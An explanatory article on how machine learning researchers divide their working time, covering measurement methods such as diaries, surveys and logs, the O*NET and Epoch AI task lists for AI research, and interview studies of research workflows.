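# How machine learning researchers spend their working time

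## What a study of working time measures

In machine learning, programs learn a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People who advance or apply machine learning divide their weeks among activities such as writing code, preparing data, starting long computations and waiting for them to finish, reading papers, and talking to colleagues. Researchers have tried to measure how they divide this time with interviews, surveys, diaries, screen recordings and computer logs. Nobody has published a measurement of the full working week for a large sample of researchers at the companies that build the most capable models. Most of the evidence describes small groups or related occupations, and a figure for one group may not hold for another.

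Interest in how machine learning researchers spend their time comes mostly from the possibility that AI might do some of their work. Knowing how researchers divide their time helps to judge which parts of AI R&D, the research and engineering used to develop and improve AI systems, AI could take over and how much that would matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how their researchers spend their time, partly because scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) may not reflect how much of the real work AI now does.

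### One project, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model, a program that produces text, would do better at arithmetic if its training data held fewer web pages with wrong sums. She reads what other people have tried, then decides to train two small models, one on the full data and one on the same data with the bad pages filtered out. Someone has to build the filter, look through samples of what it removes, and fix the cases where it throws away good pages. The next step is to write the code, which mostly means changing an existing training program, and the changes break something.

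Once the code works, she submits a training run to a cluster, a large set of linked processors that she shares with colleagues. Over hours or weeks, the run adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model fits the data. She checks occasionally whether it has crashed. When both runs finish, she compares the models, finds that the filtered one is worse, and suspects a bug.

A machine learning researcher works in loops of hypothesis, test and analysis. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and found these loops in their accounts, with smaller loops inside the larger ones. For example, a strange result halfway through an experiment starts another loop. A researcher in one of these smaller loops is debugging, analysing and planning more or less at once, but whoever classifies her hours has to choose one category. If her idea survives testing,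 she writes a paper about it, or her team uses it in its next large model or a product. She also attends meetings, helps junior colleagues and requests computing time.

Nine activities cover the project.

| Activity | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Planning and experiment design | Choosing a question; deciding which comparison would answer it |
| Data work | Collecting, cleaning, labelling and inspecting data |
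| Coding and debugging | Writing programs, finding and fixing faults, making code faster |
| Launching and monitoring runs | Getting processors, submitting jobs, checking on them, restarting failures |
| Analysis | Comparing results; working out why a model behaves as it does |
| Reading | Papers and technical documentation |
| Writing | Papers, reports and documentation |
| Meetings | Scheduled meetings and informal talk about the work |
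| Management and administration | Supervising people, hiring, budgets, forms |

An activity is a broad kind of work that researchers spend time on, whereas a task is a piece of work with its own goal. Fixing a failed training run is one task that can involve several activities, such as monitoring (reading the run's error messages), debugging, and talking to whoever looks after the cluster.

Chan and colleagues propose a different list, with no entry for data work, writing papers or management. It has three entries for working with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI systems produce, and debugging their behaviour. Supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, counts as coding on one list but not on the other, so a researcher who hands her programming to an agent can appear to have stopped coding.

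*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives approximate hours for a real project in which one researcher spent ten days getting AI agents to generate multiple-choice questions. Of about 80 hours, framing the problem took 8, acquiring and formatting data took 10, "pipeline engineering and operations" took 42, and two further categories took the other 20. These figures are one person's rough accounting of an applied project. They also show a common difficulty with using other people's categories. The largest category combines building scripts with testing and running them, so readers can't work out how much of the time went to coding.

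### Whose week it is

An academic researcher works at a university and divides the week between research, teaching, grant applications and students. At an AI company, a research scientist mostly chooses questions and designs experiments, while a research engineer builds and maintains the code and computing systems that run them. An applied practitioner is a data scientist or engineer who uses machine learning for a product or a decision, such as predicting which customers will cancel a subscription, and who may never publish a paper or train a large model. A general software developer may not work with machine learning at all. Developers are relevant here because people have measured their working days for decades, and it is tempting to use those measurements in place of data on the coding part of research.

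One of Owen's interviewees said that most AI jobs combine research and engineering, whatever the title. The size of a person's experiments may distinguish their work better than their title does. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those directly involved in large ones found running them a serious challenge, and one kept a spreadsheet just to organise training jobs. Only two of the eight interviewees described this work in enough detail to distinguish its parts, so the interviews are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

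### Five quantities that studies report

A time share is the fraction of a person's working hours that goes to one activity. In *Time Warp* (2025), software developers reported the hours they spend on each activity in a typical week, and the researchers divided each answer by that developer's total. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding about 11% and debugging about 9%. Any ranking of activities by time share depends on how finely the questionnaire divides them. Meetings rank first here only because coding and debugging are listed separately, and those two together make up roughly a fifth of the week.

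It is easy to mistake how often something happens for how much time it takes. In *Understanding Software Development Processes, Organizations, and Technologies*, Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) followed programmers who worked on a switching system of more than ten million lines of code. About 68% of the unplanned contacts they observed, such as phone calls and visits from colleagues, lasted less than five minutes, but all unplanned contact added up to an average of 75 minutes a day. Frequent activities can also take little time in total. A researcher who glances at a training run twenty times a day, for half a minute each time, spends ten minutes on it, though she may well remember watching it all day.

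A study of working time also doesn't measure how important each task is. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time compared with engineering and debugging. An AI system that took over all the planning would save researchers few hours, but it might still change the research a great deal, for better or worse.

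Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of a job or project to its end, whether or not anyone is attending to it. People who want to know how fast research moves usually care about this measure, which can be almost unrelated to working hours.

The last quantity is how much less time something takes since a person adopted a tool. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers what percentage speed-up AI tools give them on a task, or how many hours a week the tools save. Neither answer gives a time share. A researcher who saves five hours a week on coding may have gone from ten hours to five, a speed-up (hours without AI divided by hours with it) of 2, or from thirty to twenty-five, a speed-up of 1.2. If she spends the five saved hours on more coding, her time share for coding does not change.

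### Attended, elapsed and blocked time

At six in the evening, a researcher starts a training run that takes ten hours. She spends 15 minutes launching it and watching the first results, goes home, and spends five minutes the next morning checking that it finished properly. The elapsed time is ten hours. The attended time, when a person is working on the run, is 20 minutes. Her blocked time, when she can do nothing useful until the run ends, is zero because she was at dinner or asleep.

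Suppose the same run starts at nine in the morning, her next step depends on the result, and she has nothing else to do. She still attends to it for 20 minutes in all, but the remaining seven and three-quarter hours of an eight-hour day are blocked. If she has a second project to work on, the blocked time falls back to zero, though the first project is no further along. Asked in a survey how long she spent "waiting for experiments", she could honestly answer ten hours, nearly eight, or none.

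In a study by Perry and colleagues, thirteen developers kept a diary over the course of a year, marking whether they were working on a particular project, blocked on it, or doing something else. Elapsed time was roughly 2.5 times working time, so the developers were working on the project for only about 40% of it. The largest part of the other 60% was reassignment to other projects, and it also included weekends and holidays, so it can't all be counted as blocked time. Most of the developers had two projects going at once, and Perry and colleagues conjecture that they switched between them whenever one got stuck, which hid the blocking. A study can therefore record little blocked time even when projects take far longer than the work in them.

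The gap between elapsed time and a person's working time can be even wider with AI agents. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) sets agents to improve AI systems by themselves, and waiting for training runs and for the grading of submissions took between 35% and 95% of elapsed time. That range is not enough to work out how many minutes of a person's day the agents took up.

### The instruments and their typical errors

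The easiest way to find out how people spend their time is to ask them for an estimate from memory. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, compared such estimates with time diaries and concluded that workers overstate their total hours by 5 to 10%. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, re-examined the American part of that comparison and found mistakes in its main table, including a column where the averages for men, women and everyone could not all be right. In their reanalysis, the result depended on the wording of the question. People asked in the diary survey for their *usual* weekly hours reported 3.7 hours more than their diaries showed. People asked how many hours they had *actually* worked the week before reported about an hour less than the diaries showed for the matching weeks.

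Such exaggeration is a mild problem for a survey like *Time Warp*, which asks about a typical week. If people overstated every activity by a tenth, each activity's share of their time would stay the same, but they exaggerate some activities more than others. Robinson and colleagues report that in one national study, men estimated 23 hours of housework a week and recorded 10 in their diaries, a far larger gap than studies find for paid work. *Developer Testing in The IDE* monitored 2,443 software engineers in the editors where they write code. The engineers spent about a quarter of their time on tests and believed they spent half. Some testing may have happened outside the editor, but it would take a lot to close that gap.

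In a diary, people write down what they did in order, usually for a single day, so the hours have to add up. The typical error is that the entries are too coarse. Perry and colleagues had an observer sit with some of their diarists and compared the two records. One developer's diary for a day had a single entry, high-level design from 8:00 to 18:00. The observer had 13 entries for the same day, ending at 17:05, and only about five hours were for high-level design. The rest included administration, lunch, other people's questions and a business survey. Perry and colleagues call this diary sheet typical and still judge diaries accurate for their level of detail. That is fair if the aim is to learn which project someone was on, but it seems too generous if the aim is to measure the share of time spent on each activity, since the diary doubled design's share of the day.

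Experience sampling relies little on memory. A pager or phone prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing, and the share of answers that name an activity estimates the share of time spent on it. Short interruptions are therefore counted in proportion to the time they take. The estimates are noisy unless there are many answers, and they understate busy periods and meetings because people tend to skip prompts then. According to Robinson and colleagues, "beeper" studies have also found that people spend notable amounts of time at work on things other than work, which they would be unlikely to volunteer on a questionnaire.

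Recording means having a camera, a screen-capture program or an observer follow a person through the day. It gives the finest detail and costs the most. Perry and colleagues rejected video because it would have disturbed people used to working unwatched, because someone would have had to watch more than 300 hours of tape, and because they could not have used it to ask developers why they switched tasks. Instead, an observer spent five full days with each of seven developers, three of them unannounced so that developers could not rearrange their schedules beforehand. Software can now do some of the observing, and Chan and colleagues propose using AI systems to sort what appears on researchers' screens into activities. They point out that this would miss researchers working through problems away from the office, and that employees may object to the monitoring. Because part of a researcher's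 job is to think, screen recordings probably understate planning more than any other activity.

System logs are records that tools already keep, such as saved files, finished builds and calendar entries. In *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues describe a system at Google that groups these events into sessions when they concern the same piece of work and fall within ten minutes of each other. It counts only events that the developer started, such as a click, and leaves out jobs that a machine runs on the developer's behalf, which is one way to separate attended time from the rest. To check the system, 25 engineers kept a diary for a day. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement, logs and diaries agreed at 0.84 for email, 0.81 for reviewing code and 0.69 for writing it, but only at 0.45 for development time as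 a whole. The mismatches came from tools without logs, meetings missing from the calendar data, people doing two things at once, and engineers forgetting to write things in their diaries. The typical error in logs, though, comes from the gaps between events. When Google's team began to record when engineers switched to and from the code review window, measured review time rose by about two hours a week per engineer, although the engineers had not changed how they worked.

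Logs of coding agents record when a person typed an instruction, but not how long she had been reading before that. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) uses such logs to estimate how much time people spent on one research project, including a competition entry. For some inputs, the log did not contain the agent's preceding answer, so the paper had to assume a reading time. Changing that assumption from zero to five minutes per input raised the total from about 20 hours to about 36.

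A task inventory is a structured list of the tasks that make up an occupation, and it doesn't measure how long they take. The best known is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone. Such lists are good for noticing work that other studies overlook. The typical error is to count tasks as if each took up the same amount of the week. If AI systems could do half the tasks on a list, those tasks might take up a tenth of a researcher's hours or most of them.

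## Official and specialised lists of research tasks

Most estimates of how AI will change a job start with O\*NET's list of the tasks in that job. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most of this research relies heavily on O\*NET data. O\*NET is a weak basis for estimates about machine learning research because its task list leaves out much of what researchers do and its surveys don't cover how long a task takes.

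### How O\*NET collects and rates tasks

Analysts write O\*NET's task statements. Under the programme's procedures, they research an occupation mainly on the internet, which is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers, and then revise the old statements or write new ones. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme afterwards gathers "write-in" tasks from people who hold the job and from experts on the occupation, and uses them to decide whether the list needs new entries.

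Workers also rate the tasks. They say whether each task is part of their job and, if it is, how often they do it. The results go into O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file, which covers 911 occupations and has three scales. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Frequency has seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", and the file gives the percentage of respondents who chose each.

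O\*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines a core task as one with a relevance of at least 67% and an average importance of at least 3, and classes every other task as supplemental. A core task needn't take much time. For example, applying for processors is a core task if every researcher at a company has to do it once a year and none of them could work without processors, even if the application takes only an afternoon.

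The ratings can also be old. O\*NET's 25.0 release, in 2020, updated 100 of roughly 900 occupations with answers from workers and experts. A delay of a few years probably matters more in AI research than in most jobs.

### The two nearest occupations

The closest match to a researcher at an AI company is O\*NET's entry for *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, an occupation with about 40,300 workers in the United States in 2024. The entry lists 15 tasks. Six are management: scheduling other people's work, setting organisational goals, setting performance standards, running departments, hiring and training staff, and handling budgets. Another is maintaining network hardware and security. VAView's careers page for the same occupation, which uses O\*NET data, classes 11 of the 15 tasks as core and 4 as supplemental. The supplemental tasks are network maintenance and three of the management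 tasks, so the other three management tasks are core.

No task on the list mentions training a model, running an experiment, or reading or writing a paper. The task closest to coding is "Design computers and the software that runs them."

The survey answers suggest that the occupation is very mixed. Of the respondents, 64% talk on the telephone every day, and 49% call dealing with outside customers or the public extremely important, which would be surprising among people who train language models. Their job titles include "Computer Specialist" and "Control System Computer Scientist". O\*NET also files PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, under database query software. The survey asks about time, but not about the time spent on each task. Of the respondents, 58% typically work 40 hours a week, and 54% sit "continually or almost continually".

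O\*NET's *Data Scientists* entry lists 16 tasks and covers a much larger group, about 202,900 workers in 2023. Most are applied practitioners, and some of their tasks, such as designing opinion polls, have little to do with AI research. Even so, this list is closer to the daily work of machine learning. The table compares both entries with the nine activities of a research project.

| Activity | Research scientists | Data scientists |
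|---|---|---|
| Planning and experiment design | Evaluate whether project plans are feasible | Identify business problems that data analysis can address |
| Data work | None | Clean and manipulate raw data |
| Coding and debugging | Design computers and software | Write new functions or applications |
| Launching and monitoring runs | None | None |
| Analysis | Analyse problems logically and model them mathematically | Compare models with statistical measures |
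| Reading | None | Read scientific articles and conference papers |
| Writing | None | Present results in writing |
| Meetings | Meet managers and vendors; consult users | Present results orally; recommend solutions |
| Management and administration | Six tasks, including budgets and staffing | None |

Someone who trains models at an AI company would probably recognise more of her week in the data scientists' list than in the one for her own occupation. But the data scientists' list, unlike the other, had no ratings. Analysts wrote its tasks in 2020, according to O\*NET's update record, and in 2025 O\*NET was still collecting data for other parts of the profile. Neither list includes launching and monitoring a training run, which is a job in itself at some AI companies.

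### From frequencies to hours

Frequency alone doesn't show which tasks take the most time. A ten-minute task done every working day takes 50 minutes a week, while an eight-hour task done once a week takes 480 minutes, almost ten times as long.

Economists have still converted O\*NET's frequencies into time shares. The most careful recent attempt is Bouquet and Sheffi's *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (2026), which starts by assigning each answer a number of occurrences per year.

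| Answer | Assumed occurrences per year |
|---|---|
| Not part of the job | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

They then average over all respondents, including those who never do the task. Suppose 80% of workers say a task is part of their job, and half of those do it daily (counted as 260 times a year) while the other half do it more than once a week (counted as 104). The average worker then does it 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146, times a year.

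To get from occurrences to time, one has to know how long each occurrence lasts. If a worker does task *k* μₖ times a year and it takes dₖ hours each time, its time share is

μₖdₖ / Σⱼ μⱼdⱼ

where the sum covers all the tasks in the occupation. O\*NET has data on μ and none on d. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore set d to 1 for every task, so that each task's share of occurrences stands in for its share of time.

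If a researcher's job consisted only of the two tasks above, say a ten-minute check on overnight training runs every working day and a full day of analysis every week, the checks would take 9% of her time and the analysis 91%. On the questionnaire, she would tick "daily" for the checks. Once a week is less than "more than weekly", so if she read the options strictly she would tick "more than monthly" for the analysis. The weights would then be 260 and 24, and the method would give the checks 92% of her time and the analysis 8%, nearly the reverse of the true split. If she read the options loosely and ticked "more than weekly" for the analysis, the checks would still get 71%.

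Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long stretches of "deep work". To test how much this matters, they recalculate the shares on the assumption that non-routine tasks, which call for judgment and problem-solving, take longer each time than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% when they take five times as long. Bouquet and Sheffi conclude that frequency matters more than duration, because their frequency weights range from 1 to 2,080 and durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten.

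This conclusion may be fair for the economy as a whole, but the test gives it only weak support for research. The durations in the two-task job differ by a factor of 48, and a researcher's real tasks also vary widely, from glancing at a graph to writing a paper. The test also applies the same multiplier to every non-routine task. If all the tasks in a job are non-routine, the multiplier cancels out and the shares don't change, even if they were very wrong to begin with. Most of the 15 tasks for research scientists look non-routine, so the test could hardly have detected an error in that occupation.

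The shares also depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. When Bouquet and Sheffi tried a scheme in which the highest weight was only 100 times the lowest, the shares barely changed (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). With weights based on a 365-day working year, R² fell to 0.67, although the ranking of tasks stayed much the same.

Despite these problems, Bouquet and Sheffi's method uses more information than the usual alternatives. Many economists build on a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues of tasks exposed to language models. Bouquet and Sheffi point out that Eloundou and colleagues either counted all tasks equally or gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Under the two-to-one rule, each of the research scientists' 11 core tasks gets just under 8% of the total, so designing computers and software counts as much as developing and interpreting organisational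 goals. Across occupations, Bouquet and Sheffi find that the three largest tasks account for 31% of the work on average. In an occupation with 19 tasks, the median number, equal weights would give any three tasks 16%.

The wording of the tasks would still be a problem even with better durations. One of the research scientists' tasks is to "approve, prepare, monitor, and adjust operational budgets", which combines four activities, and AI could do some of them long before others. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) argue that such compound tasks make it hard to tell which part of a task matters in a given case. They broke O\*NET's roughly 20,000 tasks into about 16,000 "atomic activities", each with a verb and an object, such as "select method". The total is lower because the same activity appears in many tasks. This makes the existing statements more precise,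 but it can't add the experiments that O\*NET's analysts left out.

### Epoch AI's list for AI research

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho drew up their own list for Epoch AI in June 2026. They argue that O\*NET's tasks are too broad to track. For example, the first task for research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", and almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. They find this largely understandable, since O\*NET's makers set out to map the whole American economy before language models existed.

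They wanted a finer list because forecasts of automated AI research tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI systems complete in tests. An AI system may be able to adapt a small language model to a new use but not to coordinate five projects with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. A full list of the work could at least show which parts a forecast leaves out.

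The list covers the research workflow of a company that builds the most capable models. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives its six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The earlier example of a researcher who filters wrong sums out of her training data fits them easily. She decides that the question is worth asking, designs a comparison of two models, builds the filter, runs the training, analyses the results and writes them up. She may well repeat the earlier steps several times before the write-up.

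Each category has inputs and outputs, and the list divides it into subcategories and then into tasks. For Run, the input might be a benchmark with its supporting code and infrastructure, and the output would be a set of final results. Run has three subcategories:

- **Monitoring runs** means watching training and evaluation while they are in progress, catching problems as they appear, and getting a faulty run back on track.
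- **Hardware infrastructure operations** means keeping large clusters healthy and busy, and getting them working again quickly after a failure.
- **Inference reliability engineering** means keeping finished models fast and stable for the people who use them.

The closest O\*NET task to any of these is the one on network maintenance. The researcher with the data filter would do some of the monitoring herself, but at a large company other people would probably look after the processors, and people she has never met might keep the public product running.

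Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly take over parts of it at very different times. It also divided work that depends on "taste" more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about how soon AI will have taste. Epoch AI considered arranging the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages, and others would have fitted none.

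The splitting rule suits a list for tracking automation, but it makes the number of tasks a poor guide to time. Suppose researchers spend ten hours a week on a kind of coding that AI will master all at once, and half an hour deciding which experiment to scale up. The coding counts as one task, but the decision might count as three because its parts call for different kinds of judgment. If AI took over the coding, that would remove one of the four tasks but about 95% of the hours.

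### Ratings from 0 to 5

Each of the more than sixty tasks has a rating for how far current AI systems automate it. The examples on the right of the table show how the scale applies to building the data filter.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes the filter with no AI tools |
| 1 | AI is occasionally handy but doesn't change how the work happens | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
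| 2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A coding assistant suggests lines, and she checks each one |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction | An agent writes most of the filter, while she sets the rules and joins the pieces |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | She asks for a filter that removes wrong sums, corrects the agent once or twice, and approves the result |
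| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent builds the filter and puts it to use without her |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and they call the exercise quite subjective. They hope a better version could provide a number to follow over time, and suggest that internal benchmarks might be one way to improve the ratings.

A simple average would be a bad choice for that number. Thirty tasks at 5 and thirty at 0 average 2.5, and so do thirty at 2 and thirty at 3. In the first case AI has taken over half the list, while in the second people still direct all of it. Epoch AI's authors also have in mind the fraction of tasks above some level. That measure avoids this problem but still counts a five-minute task the same as a five-day one.

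The scale mostly describes who does the work, so a rating does not translate into a speed-up. A researcher may spend as long correcting an agent at level 4 as she would have spent writing the filter herself, and a good coding assistant at level 2 may halve her hours.

### How far to trust the list, and what to use it for

The list doesn't include hours for the tasks. Envisioning describes it as drawing partly on interviews with AI researchers, but Epoch AI's own account mentions only a literature review and brainstorming, though the authors thank Owen, who had interviewed researchers in 2024, for feedback. They call the list a first attempt and ask readers to report missing tasks. It appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI describes as carrying more opinionated or informal pieces, which present only their authors' views.

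Epoch AI's list is also hard to weight by time because it describes a company's work, and probably nobody does all sixty tasks. O\*NET's tasks belong to one occupation, so it at least makes sense to ask how a typical worker divides her week among them. Weighting Epoch AI's tasks would require knowing how many people at the company do each one and how many hours each person spends on it. A company with many infrastructure engineers would get very different weights from one that rents its processors and leaves the maintenance to the supplier.

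Some work may not fit on a task list. Putka and colleagues warn that studies that look only at tasks may overstate AI's effect on a job, because they ignore contextual performance (roughly, helping colleagues and keeping an organisation working) and the ability to adapt to change. They reviewed studies of ordinary occupations, but a research team also depends on people who interrupt their own work to help someone else with a bug.

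Epoch AI itself raises a more basic doubt about its list. AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. For example, they might not need to write memos summarising their main findings, since they may have other ways of informing each other. AI could then automate the research without ever doing some of the listed tasks. This is a serious problem for using the list to forecast the end of human research, but it matters much less for finding out what people do now.

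The best argument for Epoch AI's list is that studies of researchers' time currently use different categories. The accounts of the ten-day project with AI agents, for instance, grouped writing scripts with running them, whereas Epoch AI's list separates Build from Run. With a shared list, one company could survey its researchers on how much AI speeds up each task, and another could sort its records of AI use under the same headings, such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". Epoch AI compares this to Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study how people use AI while preserving their privacy. It also suggests that companies use the same terms in model cards, the documents that accompany new models. Records of AI use would still leave out tasks that people do without AI, so they couldn't replace the surveys.

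A survey could easily add hours by asking how often someone does each task and how long it usually takes. The answers would supply both μ and d for the formula that Bouquet and Sheffi had to simplify. Two questions on each of more than sixty tasks would make a long questionnaire, but most people could skip most of it if the survey first asked, as O\*NET does, whether each task is part of their job. The answers would be self-reports and would include the usual exaggerations, but they would still be a better basis for time shares than assuming that every task takes equally long.

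## Interviews about the research workflow

Unlike a task list, interviews can show how one piece of work leads to the next and which pieces researchers find slow. Owen's 2024 study for Epoch AI has the most detailed accounts from people who develop AI, but it describes their work before coding agents were widely used. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that such agents "basically didn't work before December", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. When Owen's interviewees talked about AI in their own work, they mostly meant assistants such as Copilot, which suggests code as a person types.

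### Eight people, one hour each

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional contacts and referrals. Eight took part. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had helped to develop large language models, and two described their jobs as mostly management.

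The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a list of questions but could follow up on the answers. Each was planned to last an hour, with only 10 to 20 minutes for describing a typical day and its main tasks. Most of the rest went to predictions about automation and reactions to two proposed tests for AI systems. Across all eight interviews, that comes to 80 to 160 minutes on daily work, plus anything mentioned later in passing.

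Owen then used thematic coding, which involved marking the themes in the answers to each question, noting which interviewees raised each theme, and going over the material again to add what they said later. The coding built on an earlier paper's description of the research cycle. Most or all interviewees gave examples for each main stage, so the cycle seems to fit their work, but someone who started from another description might have divided the same answers differently.

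### From a question to a result

Researchers begin the cycle by creating hypotheses, at two levels of planning. In high-level planning they choose a problem and a direction, and in detailed planning they turn the idea into particular experiments and put them in order. One interviewee described looking for an experiment with two possible outcomes, each of which would favour a different hypothesis. For the researcher whose training data contains pages with wrong sums, the high-level idea is that these pages harm the model, and the detailed plan is to train one model with them and one without.

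The next stage has a misleading name. Owen calls it "designing experiments", but it contains nearly all the programming, in three forms:

- **Prototype engineering** produces the first working version of an experiment. One interviewee starts with a very simple baseline and adds complexity gradually. Another takes puzzling behaviour in a big model and tries to reproduce it in the smallest possible example.
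- **Performance engineering** improves something measurable, such as speed or memory use, in code that already works. The programmer times the code, finds the slow part, rewrites it and times it again.
- **Debugging** means reproducing a fault, finding its cause and fixing it. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of it for a fairly complex training method.

Anyone who compares these interviews with a survey should check where the coding went, because many surveys would count "designing experiments" as planning.

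Running experiments also has two parts, organising the runs and watching them. Analysis comes last, and one interviewee described it as searching a model's test results for weaknesses, for example finding that the model got only half the items in one subtask right and that one kind of behaviour explained most of the errors.

Interviewees also described two activities outside the cycle. Seven mentioned studying other work, which includes reading papers and other people's code and attending talks. They mostly did this early in a project, often to check that an idea was new. Six stressed communication, by which they mostly meant informal talk with collaborators. One had to catch up on messages because other people's projects were waiting for the replies, and sometimes needed data from elsewhere because a published paper could not be reproduced.

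Interviewees often mentioned papers and documentation only as an afterthought. One called writing the paper the easiest part, since the work had usually come together by then. Even easy writing can take two weeks, though, so this remark doesn't show how much time it took.

### The loop inside the loop

Time recorded as debugging can include small research cycles within a larger one. In one interviewee's example, her team can't load a saved model from an external library correctly, and nobody knows why. She first suspects the code that spreads the work over many processors, so she trains on a single machine without it and compares the result with a known correct one. If that works, she adds the other components back one at a time until the fault returns. She might also run a model she trusts through the same system. Each step has a hypothesis, an experiment and a result.

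The small cycle can also change the large one. Suppose the researcher with the data filter finds that her filtered model did worse because the filter removed long worked solutions as well as wrong sums. While looking for a bug, she has learned something about which data matter. Whether those hours count as debugging or analysis depends on what she found, so she couldn't have classified them at the time.

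*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) draws on five interviews with researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024. The researchers pointed out that the time spent on bugs depends on what counts as a bug. In a broad sense, a researcher who misunderstands her question, runs an experiment and then realises that the question was misguided has spent the whole time on a bug. In a narrow sense, only coding errors count. One of Owen's interviewees put debugging at about 70% of coding time, but only if it includes everything after the code first fails.

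### How quick is planning?

Owen's finding that planning is vital but quick rests partly on a comparison with engineering and debugging, which all eight interviewees described as time-consuming. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique in which a model compares each word with only some of the others. The same person said that an AI system able to carry out well-defined experiments would take over 60% of their time. Another interviewee thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If that means three days in three months, the saving is about 5%.

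Neither interviewee had records. Both were asked how much time an imaginary AI system would save, and they may have disagreed about which experiments count as well defined.

Nobody estimated how much time planning takes. Owen writes that this time is unclear because planning overlaps with designing experiments and studying other work, and calls planning quick only "to the extent" that it has dedicated time. The qualification matters because planning can continue during coding. One interviewee argued that, when the work is new, writing the code yourself and seeing all the decisions it requires is part of the research. For example, while writing her filter, the researcher comes across a web page that quotes a pupil's wrong sum to correct it. She has to decide, while coding, whether her hypothesis covers all wrong sums or only uncorrected ones.

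Suppose she spent 3 hours on planning and 30 on engineering. If a tenth of the engineering time went to such decisions, counting it as planning would double her planning time to 6 hours. Planning would equal engineering only if 13.5 of the 30 hours were reclassified. So on these invented figures the ranking is fairly robust, but a small change in the definition of planning could double the estimate of how long it takes. Reading is also hard to classify, because a search meant to check whether an idea is new may well end with a better idea.

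### Seniority and the size of experiments

The more senior interviewees spent less time on engineering because they had moved towards managing other researchers. Owen's full report says engineering was a core part of the work "in most cases". The shorter web version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), says "in all cases", even for people who had become more senior. The full report is probably more accurate, since one interviewee said that people in AI who aren't doing engineering are almost always managing people who are.

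Senior and junior researchers also divide the planning. An adviser may supply the idea for a project and leave a student to work out the experiments. Half an hour of the adviser's week can then lead to a month of work for the student, so the average share of time a team spends on planning will depend on how many students it has per adviser.

According to Forethought's interviewees, the time it takes to write the code usually limits small experiments, while the main constraint on large ones is how long they take to run. Researchers lose little time to bugs in large experiments because they have normally found them at a smaller scale first. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, tends to produce more coding errors than other kinds of experiment.

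Large experiments also create work that outsiders rarely hear about. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, and said most of this work would never appear in a typical research paper.

### Engineers who keep models running

Unlike a research project, a model in a product needs attention for as long as people use it. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for such models, in applications that included chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022 and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Six of the engineers worked at small companies, six at medium-sized ones and six at large ones.

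The final version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes a four-stage loop. Engineers prepare data, experiment with improvements, release a promising change to a growing fraction of users while checking how it performs, and then monitor the live model and respond when it fails. Many add these failures to the data they use to test the next version.

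These engineers spent less of their time preparing data than earlier studies of data scientists would suggest, because their companies often had separate teams for it. Shankar and colleagues don't say how much less. In their experiments, the engineers preferred to change a model's input data rather than the model itself. Many had not built the model they maintained, and one said that some of the company's models were six or seven years old.

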